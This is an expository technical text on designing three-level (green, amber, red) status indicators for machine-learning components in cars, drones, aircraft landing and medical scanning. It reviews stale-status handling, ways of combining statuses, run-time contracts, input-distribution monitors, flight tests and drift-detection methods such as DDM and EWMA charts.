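Mapping true, inconclusive and false to green, amber and red works badly for the most common kind of safety rule, such as a rule that the car never exceeds a posted limit by more than 10 km/h. One violation makes the verdict false for good. Until then, the verdict is inconclusive because the car could still break the rule later, so the indicator would stay amber throughout a trip with no violations. The designer can avoid this by writing the rule about a completed period, such as the last ten seconds, for which the verdict can be true.

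A verdict may also be inconclusive because the monitor observes too little. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define the verdict relative to an observer, so it is true or false only if that observer's observations are enough to decide. More driving will not help if the decisive sensor is missing. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) splits the verdicts further, into six. One means that the outcome is unknown but that, from the monitor's point of view, no violation can follow. Another means that anything can still happen. A speed cap makes sense for the second of these verdicts but would be hard to justify for the first.

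Amber can mean that performance is known to be reduced or that it is uncertain, and the two call for different actions. If tests show that light fog lowers the sign reader's accuracy to 95% and that an 80 km/h speed cap compensates, the car can keep the cap until the fog clears. If the fog sensor has failed, the car could be in light fog, thick fog or none. The cap then has to be low enough for the thickest fog consistent with the remaining evidence, and the car should gather more evidence, for example by comparing more signs with its map. If the uncertainty remains after a set deadline, the sign reader's status should change to red.

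One amber lamp can still cover both cases if the status includes a machine-readable reason. If the design allows only one response, it has to be the stricter one.

### Missing and stale status

Sometimes the monitor crashes or its cable comes loose, and no status arrives. If the speed controller keeps using the last value and that value was green, the car will stay at green indefinitely. Each status therefore needs a time stamp and an expiry time, after which the controller must stop treating it as green.

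ROS originally specified only OK, Warn and Error, and later added a fourth value for this case. A user of a ROS question site, 130s (2012), pointed out in *diagnostic_msg/DiagnosticStatus should have "stale"?* that a program for grouping statuses was already publishing a fourth value missing from the message definition. According to *Changelog for package diagnostic_msgs*, the developers added it in April 2014, and *DiagnosticStatus* now lists OK, WARN, ERROR and STALE. *HealthStatus* uses "stale" for a component that has not started or whose status nobody can determine.

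The fourth value, "stale", is useful because it means that there is no current result, while the other three are all results of a check. Showing an error instead might lead a mechanic to replace a working camera when the fault is in the network. The machine must still act in some way when the status is stale, so a three-level indicator has to map "stale" to amber or red. Amber is defensible if the restriction it imposes is safe without any information from the monitor. Otherwise, the indicator should show red.

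The expiry time of a status should depend on the hazard. In ROS, the *diagnostic_aggregator* program groups statuses, and items that belong to no configured group go stale after 5 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres in that time. If the designer can accept only 15 metres of driving on an old status, the status has to expire after half a second. Open Robotics warns that its diagnostics may travel over unreliable connections and will not stop a robot, so a status that controls speed needs a separate, reliable channel.

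Developers disagree about how serious a stale status is. The software promoted in the forum thread treats it as critical by default. The rover's developer objected that satellite positioning goes stale by design in every reception blackout, and had downgraded it to a warning to stop constant alarms. Both developers came to prefer switching the check off while it cannot work. That stops the nuisance alarms but also removes a source of evidence, so a car in a tunnel still needs other grounds for a green status. The rover's developer also wanted a separate state for a sensor that has never reported, which suggests a configuration mistake rather than a breakdown. To detect that, the software needs a list of expected sensors.

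A current status can also be wrong. The same developer's positioning software was badly broken three times in a year while every status was current and read OK. In one case, the software was discarding all of its good satellite fixes.

### Combining several components

Most machines have more than one learned component, and a driver can't watch a lamp for each. The simplest way to combine their statuses is to take the worst one, which is what ROS's grouping program usually does. Suppose a car on the motorway has a lane finder at green, a sign reader at amber and a parking-space detector at red. The combined status is red, so the car would leave the motorway because of a detector it doesn't need there.

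A better rule asks which components each function needs. The table assumes that separate, assured sensors deal with obstacles.

| Function | Learned components needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | Lane finder and sign reader | Amber |
| Automatic parking | Parking-space detector | Red |
| Pulling on to the hard shoulder | Lane finder | Green |

Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles, gives each mode its own status based on the components that mode depends on. Autoware's *Diagnostics* gives an example in which a camera error puts the perception unit into error, which also puts the autonomous mode into error. The emergency mode stays OK because it depends only on the vehicle interface. If the system had applied the worst component status to every mode, it would have marked the emergency mode as faulty just when the car needed it.

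The units in such a graph can also combine their inputs in different ways, and Autoware's *diagnostic graph aggregator* offers AND and OR among its options. The three-valued logic in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) ranks false below unknown and unknown below true. Its "or" takes the higher value, and with its rule for negation, "and" takes the lower. A function that needs all its components therefore has the status of the worst one, and a function that needs only one of them has the status of the best. Taking the best is justified only when the components are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so two cameras in the same fog are a weak backup for each other.

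Rules that depend on the function can also give the wrong status. If an engineer forgets that motorway driving needs the sign reader, the car will show green even when the reader is at red. Taking the worst status across all components avoids that mistake, so it is a sensible default for any component whose role nobody has analysed.

Both methods can also miss the combined risk of several components. In the earlier cost model, amber meant a 0.6% to 22.5% probability that a component is unfit. Three components at 9% each are all amber. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least one is unfit is 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. If any one of them could cause the same harm, the function should be red. The designer should check such combinations in advance and set tighter limits for components that a function uses together.

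### Run-time contracts

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, objects to combining evidence into a single number to decide what a system may do. The paper concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but a status monitor that averaged its evidence would have the same problem. A clean lens and a familiar road could outweigh a clear sign that the reader was failing.

Zabolotnii instead proposes a run-time assurance contract. The contract specifies which actions the system may take alone, which need review and which are forbidden. It also specifies which components may perform each task, what happens after each result, which people must be available and how quickly, and what record each step leaves. Its mandatory checks, called gates, can each pass, fail or be unknown. An action goes ahead only if every applicable gate passes, so an unknown result blocks it just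 as a failure does. For example, an agent preparing a medication order must stop if the patient's medication list is out of date. After it refreshes the list, a qualified clinician must still approve the order within a set time.

To test the idea, Zabolotnii compared gates with a weighted sum of three risk signals in a coding task. The weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refused an action only if the sum reached 0.6, so no single signal could cause a refusal. The weighted sum let through 56 of 63 constructed faults that the system should have blocked, while the gates let through none. But this result depends heavily on the threshold. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals from the same detectors, the two rules agree on every case if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one signal is then enough to refuse. With the best settings, chosen in hindsight,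 the weighted sum matched the gates exactly. On a second set of cases, which another company's AI model wrote without seeing the gates, both rules let through 35 of 79 faults, many because no detector covered them.

The objection is therefore to letting good evidence cancel bad evidence, which a three-level status doesn't have to do. If its colour is the worst result among a function's mandatory checks, one failure is enough to change it. Three colours cannot show the rest of the contract, such as which check failed, which software version the evidence covers and whether a clinician or driver is free to take over. The contract also has to track changes over time. A variant that kept accepting old approvals after the circumstances or rules had changed gave the expected result in only 13 of 18 scripted sequences.

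The two designs can work together if each colour stands for a list of permitted actions. The contract allows the car to drive at any legal speed at green, blocks anything above 80 km/h at amber, and blocks every action that relies on the sign reader at red. The colour alone shows the driver and the other software which list is in force, and the gates determine when the colour changes.

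## Judging the status from the inputs when no correct answer is available

The sample definition of amber needs an estimate of how many images the sign reader gets right, which the car cannot count as it drives. But engineers can add fog to labelled images beforehand and measure the sign reader's accuracy on them. The car then only has to recognise which of the tested conditions it is in, which is easier.

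### Training a monitor on degraded images

In 2024, Vardal and colleagues at the universities of York and Oxford published a seven-step method of this kind, which they tried out on a sign reader.

1. Choose the factors that may spoil the component's inputs, and write a formula that imitates each one. The researchers chose haze, which fog or spray can cause, and blur, which can come from rain or grease on the lens.
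2. Apply the formulas to a clean dataset at several strengths and in every combination. The clean dataset held 4,110 small photographs of German speed-limit signs. Five levels each of haze and blur, counting zero as a level, gave 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total.
3. Run the component on every dataset and record its accuracy. The sign reader got 98% of the clean images right.
4. Label each dataset by comparing this accuracy with safety thresholds. At 70% or more the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it has a limited top speed, and below 40% it ends autonomous operation by stopping or handing over to a person. Fifteen datasets allowed normal driving, seven called for limited speed and three for an end to autonomous operation.
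5. Pool the labelled images and split them, here with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
6. Train the monitor to predict the label from the image alone. The researchers used a convolutional neural network, a common design for images, and did not tune it extensively.
7. Test the monitor on the images held back. It chose the right label for 92% of them.

The haze formula mixes each pixel with a fog colour:

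new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

With ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and with ε = 1 it becomes a uniform patch. After looking at some results, the researchers capped ε at 0.8 for haze to keep the images realistic. At 0.8, the contrast between the digits and their background falls to a fifth of the original. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

Each label applies to a whole dataset. If the reader gets 35% of a dataset right, every image in it is labelled red, including the ones the reader got right. The monitor therefore learns to recognise conditions in which the reader often fails, not individual mistakes. This suits a status indicator, which has to describe a stretch of driving. It also means nobody has to supply the correct sign once the car is on the road.

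### How much the 92% is worth

A monitor that always output green would score 60%, because 15 of the 25 equally large datasets are green. The trained monitor is clearly better, with 8% errors instead of 40%. But the 8% error rate does not distinguish between errors that cause a needless slowdown and errors that leave a failing reader in full use.

The test set had 20,550 images, of which about 12,330 were green, 5,754 amber and 2,466 red. An accuracy of 92% leaves about 1,644 errors. If these were all green images that the monitor called amber, the car would sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but if they were all red images called green, the monitor would have missed two thirds of the conditions in which the car should stop. An assessor should therefore first check the paper's confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones. The number of red images called green matters most,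 followed by the other two errors that make the status look better than it is: red called amber and amber called green.

The test was probably also too easy. Each photograph has 25 versions, which the researchers shuffled before splitting, so on average 20 versions of a photograph went into the training set and 5 into the test set. The monitor could have learned what particular photographs look like when clean, which would help it grade their foggy versions. Cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, doesn't solve this if the fifths share photographs. Keeping all versions of a photograph on the same side of the split would. In their 2026 work on aircraft landings, Dario and colleagues similarly kept all images of a runway together because such images are too similar to divide between the sets.

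The training and test sets also contained the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. Real fog varies continuously, but the test gives no evidence about haze strengths between the five steps used, such as 0.5. Keeping a few strengths out of training and using them only in the test would have provided that evidence with little extra work.

The thresholds are only illustrative. With a 70% limit for green, the car could misread three signs in ten at full speed. Elsewhere in the same paper, Vardal and colleagues use 90% as an example limit for normal operation and 20% for an emergency stop, and they want the real values to come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle. Changing a threshold changes the labels, so the designer has to retrain and retest the monitor.

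A more basic limit is that the monitor accounts only for a fixed list of factors. Haze and blur covered each test image evenly, whereas a raindrop on the lens blurs one patch, and the researchers plan to study uneven effects. The list did not include snow on the lower half of a sign or low sun behind it. The monitor would still rate such an image green, amber or red, because it has no status for conditions outside the list.

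### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a second approach, which needs no list of factors. It compares the inputs a component has recently received with its training data. During training, the system stores the distribution of each feature's values. During operation, it collects inputs in a buffer and calculates a statistical distance between their distribution and the stored one.

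Suppose the feature is image contrast. The empirical cumulative distribution function F(x) is the share of images with a contrast of x or less. One of the distances in SafeML, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_recent(x)|

If 30% of the training images have a contrast of 0.4 or less, but 80% of the images from the last few seconds do, D is at least 0.5. Other distances are sensitive to different changes. The Wasserstein distance, for example, measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to match the other.

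SafeML stores a separate distribution for each class of sign. It sorts recent images by the sign reader's answers because the correct ones aren't available. It therefore compares a 120 sign misread as 100 with training images of 100 signs, which may expose the mistake.

The text of the 2020 paper describes only two responses. If the distance is very low, the vehicle continues to rely on the classifier. If it is greater, the vehicle stops relying on the classifier and uses an alternative or asks the driver to take over. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2020 paper, adds a middle response to the same workflow, in which the system can request more data when the distance is slightly above the threshold. This is Wald's option of sampling for longer. It is not yet amber, because nothing limits the car while the extra data come in.

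Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, tried to derive a graded status from SafeML. They simulated a sign reader on board a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a leader. SafeML gave a yes-or-no flag for unusual images. A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence into probabilities, merged this flag with speed, spacing and sensor quality to choose among six states, from S0 (fully safe) to S5 (critical failure of perception).

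Without a flag and with the vehicle below the speed limit, S0 was the most probable state at 42%. With a flag, S5 was the most probable in all eight listed cases, at 42% to 54%, even where the reader had been right. The states in between depend on the other evidence, so changing only the flag moved the platoon from one end of the scale to the other. Adding levels after a yes-or-no monitor does not make the monitor's evidence more detailed.

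The formula for the flag requires at least one of an image's three colour channels to differ significantly from the training data, but a sentence below the formula requires all three to differ. The two versions would produce very different numbers of alarms.

### Sample sizes and thresholds

A handful of recent images will rarely match the training data exactly, even if the road has not changed. With a large training set and n independent recent images, D exceeds roughly 1.36/√n by chance one time in twenty. This threshold is about 0.25 for 30 images, 0.12 for 120 and 0.06 for 480. A small buffer of recent images therefore reveals only the largest changes, but enlarging it delays the status.

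The original SafeML paper let the user choose the buffer size. Farhad and colleagues chose it by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. They expressed that size as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. A common rule of thumb for comparing two means is to use about 16/d² samples per group for an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation then takes about 64 samples per group, and a quarter takes about 256.

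One test of this approach used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a component that classified a car's driving style as safe, moderate or dangerous. The largest sample size calculated was 91, which was multiplied by 1.3 as a margin and rounded up to 120. At 30 frames per second, collecting 120 frames takes four seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 120 metres. The margin may also be too small for camera images, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and 120 of them contain much less information than 120 separate scenes.

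Power analysis sets only the number of samples, so Farhad and colleagues set the distance threshold separately. They measured how far the misclassified test data lay from the training data, then started from that distance and raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, counting correct and false alarms at each step. They found a suitable threshold for the moderate driving style with every distance measure except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous style.

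In this test, a batch of 120 samples counted as good if the component got 80% of them right, and as bad only if it got all 120 wrong. The researchers chose this extreme definition of bad to keep false alarms low. But a component that is right half the time fits neither group, and a designer would want amber for that sort of performance. Thresholds tuned on these batches separate a working component from a useless one, so a designer who needs three levels would have to tune them again with batches of intermediate accuracy.

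Farhad and colleagues also tested the method on road signs. Their first sign reader was 99.73% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study, so they left one type of sign out of its training. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and a suitable threshold completely separated right answers from wrong ones. This is the easiest case for any such method, because a sign of an unknown type looks unfamiliar and the sign reader cannot identify it correctly. Fog is a harder case because the sign reader may still identify the sign correctly.

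*Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts SafeML to quantum machine learning, describes setting the threshold as a continuing challenge. It also notes that SafeML is one of the few techniques cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, so an assessor may well see it used in a safety case.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A statistical distance measures how unusual the inputs are, but the status depends on how often the outputs are wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope. A monitor that looks only for unusual images raises a false alarm when the model gets an unusual image right, and misses the mistake when the model gets a familiar-looking image wrong. Each model has its own scope, so retraining the sign reader changes it.

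They illustrate the problem with photographs brightened in steps. The network was right on 93.7% of the originals, and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% of the images at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no obvious point at which the images become out-of-distribution. Suppose an engineer counts every brightened image as out-of-distribution and builds a detector that applies this definition perfectly. If it receives equal numbers of originals and images at factor 2, it rejects all the brightened ones, and about 80% of those rejections are false alarms. It accepts all the originals, including the 6.3% that the network gets wrong. The detector would score 100% in a test of out-of-distribution detection while missing about a quarter of the network's errors.

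Guérin and colleagues then compared six monitors on two networks and 27 sets of unusual images, which included unknown objects, altered pictures and deliberate attacks. The monitor that was best at detecting unusual images was not necessarily the best at detecting the network's errors, and very good results on unusual images could give a false impression of safety. Engineers can avoid this problem before deployment by using labelled images to count how many errors a monitor catches. In the experiments, monitors also worked better when their training examples excluded the images that the network got wrong.

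The monitor's tolerance also affects how often it raises warnings and how often those warnings coincide with errors. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons near a sign reader's output switched on for training images it had classified correctly. In operation, their monitor raised a warning if the current pattern differed from every recorded one by more than a set number of neurons, the tolerance. For stop signs, a tolerance of zero produced warnings on 32.92% of images, and the reader was wrong on 10.13% of those. A tolerance of three produced warnings on 4.58% of images, and the reader was wrong on 54.54% of those.

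The percentages behind this apparently large improvement fit a test on just 240 images. If that was the test size, the strict monitor flagged 79 images and caught 8 errors, while the tolerant one flagged 11 and caught 6. The tolerant monitor therefore raised 66 fewer false alarms but missed two more errors. With numbers this small, another 240 images could give a different balance.

SafeML's own results also show that a classifier can be wrong on ordinary inputs. Aslansefat and colleagues used the distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy as well. On one artificial dataset, the estimates from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance were within 7 percentage points of the lowest measured accuracy for four of the five classifiers. The fifth classifier's inputs were ordinary, but it could only separate the two classes with a straight line, which was impossible in that dataset, and its accuracy fell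 as low as 51%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 77%, and an estimate that combined two other distances was 99%.

### Flight tests at the German Aerospace Center

Checking the ODD avoids some of this statistical difficulty, because ordinary instruments can measure many of its limits. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flight-tested an ODD monitor. Their learned component looks for people on an air taxi's landing site. They used a six-rotor drone as the taxi and mannequins as the people.

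The component's ODD required a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera within 10 degrees of vertical and a position inside a permitted area. The researchers set these limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. The monitor calculated the height by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's altitude as measured by satellite navigation, and took the speed, angle and position from the drone's sensors. These checks do not use the camera image, so a failure of the vision network cannot corrupt them.

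The drone took 6,993 pictures over twelve flights, and the researchers labelled a random 587 of them by hand. Across the labelled pictures, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real mannequins) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of mannequins that it found) was 0.51. Among those taken inside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

This gain depends on the flight plan. The researchers deliberately flew at 80 metres, at 15 metres per second and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and a drone that rarely flies in such conditions would benefit less. A miss rate of 13% is also too high to clear a landing from one picture. The drone can hover and take up to 15 pictures a second, which helps if the misses are random but not if the network keeps missing the same person.

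A second monitor checked the image itself by calculating its brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. The designers fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and cut off the extremes where they had too little data. For one flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed despite the heavy blur, which suggests that the choice of properties matters a lot. The highest edge value with the tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1. Any threshold between those values would have detected the tape every time, though a thin film of grease would be a harder test.

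The system still makes a binary decision about the network. It accepts the detections only if the conditions checked by both monitors are met. The position monitor has three outputs, with green for inside the permitted area, orange for close to its edge and red for outside. Torens and colleagues suggest similar warning levels for the ODD as a whole so that the pilot has more time to react. Such an orange warning indicates how close the system is to a limit. It would become an amber status only if the designers knew how well the network performs near that limit, for example at 45 to 50 metres, and attached a restriction that compensates for it. In these tests, the monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot.

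### Three monitors on the same landing images

Dario and colleagues have since compared the main approaches on a single task, finding the runway in a picture taken during an aircraft's approach. Their paper, from April 2026, puts three monitors in series:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone around the normal approach path. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and allows 4 degrees to either side.
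- The out-of-distribution monitor uses the DLR's four image properties and rejects a picture if any of them is in the extreme tails of the training data.
- The model-scope monitor looks inside the network. It stores the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct detections and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen in training. The researchers counted a picture as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its outline too inaccurately. The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of all pictures, and the last two are calculated from them.

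| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good pictures rejected | Share of rejections that were errors | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | n/a | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

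Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, since together they catch about half of the network's errors and each catches some that the others miss. However, they reject 41% of all pictures. The errors they catch make up 9.7% of all pictures, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 8.2%. The network is wrong on 17.7% of the pictures the system accepts, which is not much better than the 20.2% without any monitor. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

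The ODD monitor was a much weaker indicator of errors here than in the DLR flights. The runway detector was wrong on 22% of the pictures outside the cone and 20% of those inside it, whereas the DLR network got much worse outside its limits. An ODD limit is useful evidence about fitness only if the component's performance changes at that limit, and a designer has to measure this for each limit. The ODD in the landing study also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset contained no weather information.

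In a second experiment, the researchers added fog, noise, blur and extra brightness to the pictures. In the thickest fog, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 29%. The out-of-distribution monitor caught nearly all of those errors, but it rejected 95% of all the pictures. Under the strongest noise, the error rate was 82% and the monitor rejected every picture. The rejection rates were almost the same, although the network was still fairly useful in the fog and nearly useless under the noise. A status indicator therefore can't choose between amber and red based only on how unusual the inputs are.

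The York method can supply the missing information for conditions that engineers have anticipated, because it measures the component's accuracy in each. A sensible design would have this type of monitor set the level while the current images resemble one of its degraded datasets, and use a statistical distance to detect when they resemble none. In that case nobody has measured the component's accuracy, so the status should be amber at best, with the stricter restriction suited to an unknown condition and a deadline for going to red.

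Some failures escape both the out-of-distribution and the model-scope monitor. The runway detector was wrong on 38.6% of pictures with a medium-strength frosted blur. The out-of-distribution monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all these pictures, and adding the model-scope monitor raised this to 11.2%, so the two together missed more than two thirds of the errors. Tighter limits would catch more errors but would also reject more good pictures. A car in a similar position needs evidence about the answers, such as how often its sign reader's output differs from the map.

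## Judging the status from error rates and forecasts

Some machines receive the correct answers, but too late to prevent mistakes. A clinical system may flag a scan as suspicious within seconds, while specialists settle the diagnosis days later. A factory camera may pass a metal casting, and a laboratory may later find a crack in it. In such cases the status monitor can count the component's errors instead of inferring them from the inputs.

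### The Drift Detection Method

The standard way to turn this count into three states is the Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004) for models that learn from a stream of cases. Drift is a change over time in the data or in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. For a scan reader, a new scanner that makes healthy tissue look denser might cause drift. *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (2021) credits the method as the first to define warning and drift levels, which many later algorithms adopted.

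After n cases, the monitor calculates the error rate p and its standard deviation s, which indicates how far chance alone is likely to move p:

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

While nothing changes, p settles down and s shrinks. The monitor stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. Once it has seen at least 30 cases or so, it applies two limits:

- warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min
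- drift if p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

Suppose a scan reader has made 50 errors in its first 1,000 cases and p + s is at its lowest at that point. The warning limit is then about 0.064 and the drift limit about 0.071. The table shows two possible outcomes for the next 500 cases.

| Cases | Errors | p | s | p + s | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.0069 | 0.057 | Stable |
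| 500 more, with 40 errors | 90 | 0.060 | 0.0061 | 0.066 | Warning |
| 500 more, with 49 errors | 99 | 0.066 | 0.0064 | 0.072 | Drift |

At the old error rate, 500 more cases would add about 25 errors. The status after those cases is warning if they add at least 37 errors and drift if they add at least 47. Because s is also on the left-hand side of the inequality, p only has to rise by about one standard deviation for a warning and two for drift, which is less than the factors of 2 and 3 suggest.

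MathWorks' *DriftDetectionMethod*, a current implementation, names the states Stable, Warning and Drift, and its example code plots them in green, yellow and red. The colours are misleading for a safety engineer because no state in the original method restricts the component. At the warning level, the system starts storing new cases but keeps using the old model. At the drift level, it replaces the old model with one trained only on the stored cases. If the error rate falls back before reaching the drift limit, Gama and colleagues count the warning as a false alarm.

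Automatic replacement can work well where mistakes do little harm. Gama and colleagues used it with records from an Australian electricity market to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. For the final week, a model that used only the latest 3,548 records was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 23.5% for a model that used all of them.

A safety-critical system cannot adopt this step unchanged. If the scan reader's error rate jumps from 5% to 10% after 1,000 cases, and the errors arrive at an even pace, the status changes to warning about 160 cases after the jump and to drift about 390 cases after it. The new model would learn from the 230 or so scans in between, which might include no examples of a rare cancer. Nobody would have tested the new model, and a false alarm would replace a sound model with a worse one.

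A safer design would treat warning as amber and drift as red. Amber would bring a restriction, such as having a second clinician read every scan. At red, engineers would use the stored cases to retrain the model, then test it before anyone used it. The detector must also not clear its own red status. MathWorks' example code resets the detector as soon as it detects drift, which makes sense only if a new model has already replaced the old one.

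The limits also depend on the component's own best record, not on what is safe. A reader that has always been wrong on 30% of scans stays stable, while one whose error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% may reach drift and still be good enough. The designer therefore also needs fixed limits from the safety case. If drift occurs within those limits, the indicator could show amber until somebody has found the cause.

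### Slow response and gradual change

The error rate p covers every case since the start, so the longer the good record, the longer a recent decline goes undetected. If the rate jumps from 5% to 10%, the detector takes about 390 cases to declare drift after a record of 1,000 cases, about 960 after 10,000 and about 2,800 after 100,000. Even when the failure rate jumps from 10% to 60% after case 1,000, as in MathWorks' example, the detector doesn't declare drift until case 1,078.

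Gradual change is harder still. Gama and colleagues tested three types of model on artificial data whose correct answers changed in small steps. Drift detection reduced the final error rate of a decision tree from 20.5% to 10.9%, but it reduced a neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5% and did not improve the third model's.

The Early Drift Detection Method, a 2006 variant by Baena-García and colleagues, counts the cases between consecutive errors. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, the monitor adds the average distance between errors to twice its standard deviation and keeps the highest sum so far. It warns when the current sum falls below 95% of that maximum and declares drift below 90%. If the maximum was 60 cases, the limits are 57 and 54. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of drift detectors, reports that the variant detects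 gradual drift better than the original.

However, its limits don't account for how many errors the average is based on. At a 5% error rate, the distances between errors average 20 cases, with a standard deviation of about the same size. After 50 errors, the average is still uncertain by about 14%, so chance alone can easily push it past a limit of 5% or 10%. Safety engineers want components that make few errors, but such a component would take a long time to produce a steady average.

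Discarding old cases is a more direct remedy. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a reactive version of the original method that does this while keeping both limits, and reports that it finds more gradual drifts and finds them earlier. The designer has to choose how many cases to keep, because a short record makes the estimate of p less certain.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that the interval between the warning and drift states measures the speed of the change. If drift follows a warning within a few cases, a technician should probably look for a sudden cause, such as a new scanner, before suspecting slow wear.

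### Late answers and false alarms

All these methods need the correct answers, which may arrive late. If the scan reader handles 50 scans a day and each diagnosis takes two weeks, the 390 cases needed to detect the jump to 10% arrive over eight days, and the last diagnosis comes two weeks after that. By then the reader has processed about 1,100 scans at the higher error rate. Monitors that use only the inputs can give some warning during this delay.

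The answers may also be incomplete. If only patients with flagged scans have a biopsy, the hospital learns about false alarms quickly but may not learn about missed tumours for years. The measured error rate could then stay low even as the reader misses more tumours. Specialists would need to check a random sample of the unflagged scans.

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, raise a different objection, that most detectors have no known rate of false alarms. If a detector reports five changes in 500 cases and raises a false alarm every 100 cases on average, all five may be false. If it raises one every 5,000 cases, the changes are probably real. Tuning a detector on one dataset does not ensure the same false alarm rate on another. With the same settings, one rival detector averaged 600 cases between false alarms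 on one artificial dataset and 285 on another.

Their remedy is a moving average Z that gives recent cases more weight. X is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer:

new Z = 0.8 × old Z + 0.2 × X

The chart signals drift when Z exceeds the long-run error rate by L standard deviations of Z, and signals a warning at half that distance. The designer chooses the average number of cases between false alarms, and a formula then gives the L that achieves it at the current error rate. In tests on two datasets where the two classes swapped places after 200 cases, a simple classifier was right 52% of the time without a detector. With the chart resetting it at each alarm, the classifier was right 71% of the time on one dataset and 90% on the other. Two other detectors did about as well, and one did slightly better on gradual drift.

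The published formulas need checking before use. For a target of one false alarm in 400 cases and an error rate of 5%, L is about 3.65, which puts the warning limit at 0.18 and the drift limit at 0.315. A single error raises Z to at least 0.2, so every error causes a warning. A second error within the next two cases raises Z to at least 0.328, which counts as drift. Chance alone produces such a pair about once in 225 cases, instead of the intended 400. The formula for one false alarm in 1,000 cases puts the drift limit at 0.16, so every error would count as drift.

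Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance is still right. A designer can calculate new limits by simulation, as Ross and colleagues did, and give each case much less weight so that it takes more than one mistake to turn the status amber.

### Predicting an exit from the ODD

An error count describes the past, but a car needs its status to change before it drives into thick fog. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, forecast the driving conditions a few seconds ahead, for example over ten steps of half a second. In the simplest version, a measurement G, such as visibility, is the true value F plus a random error V, and F changes by a random amount W at each step:

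G_t = F_t + V_t

F_t = F_(t−1) + W_t

The car uses the measurements so far to calculate the probability that conditions will be outside the ODD at the end of the forecast. It issues a standard warning when this probability passes one limit and a critical warning when it passes a higher one.

Suppose the ODD requires at least 100 metres of visibility, and the standard and critical warnings start at a 5% and a 20% probability of leaving it. The car forecasts visibility of 115 metres in five seconds. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 20 metres, the probability of leaving the ODD is about 23% and the warning is critical. If the fog is steadier and the standard deviation is 10 metres, the probability is about 7% and the standard warning is enough. A fixed threshold on expected visibility would give the same status in both cases.

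A standard warning only alerts the driver, so the status is not yet amber. A critical warning makes the car compare the expected results of automated and manual driving, given its estimate of the driver's attention. If manual driving looks better, the car prompts the driver to take over. Otherwise, it enters an emergency mode and stops, since it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD) and the driver isn't fit to take over.

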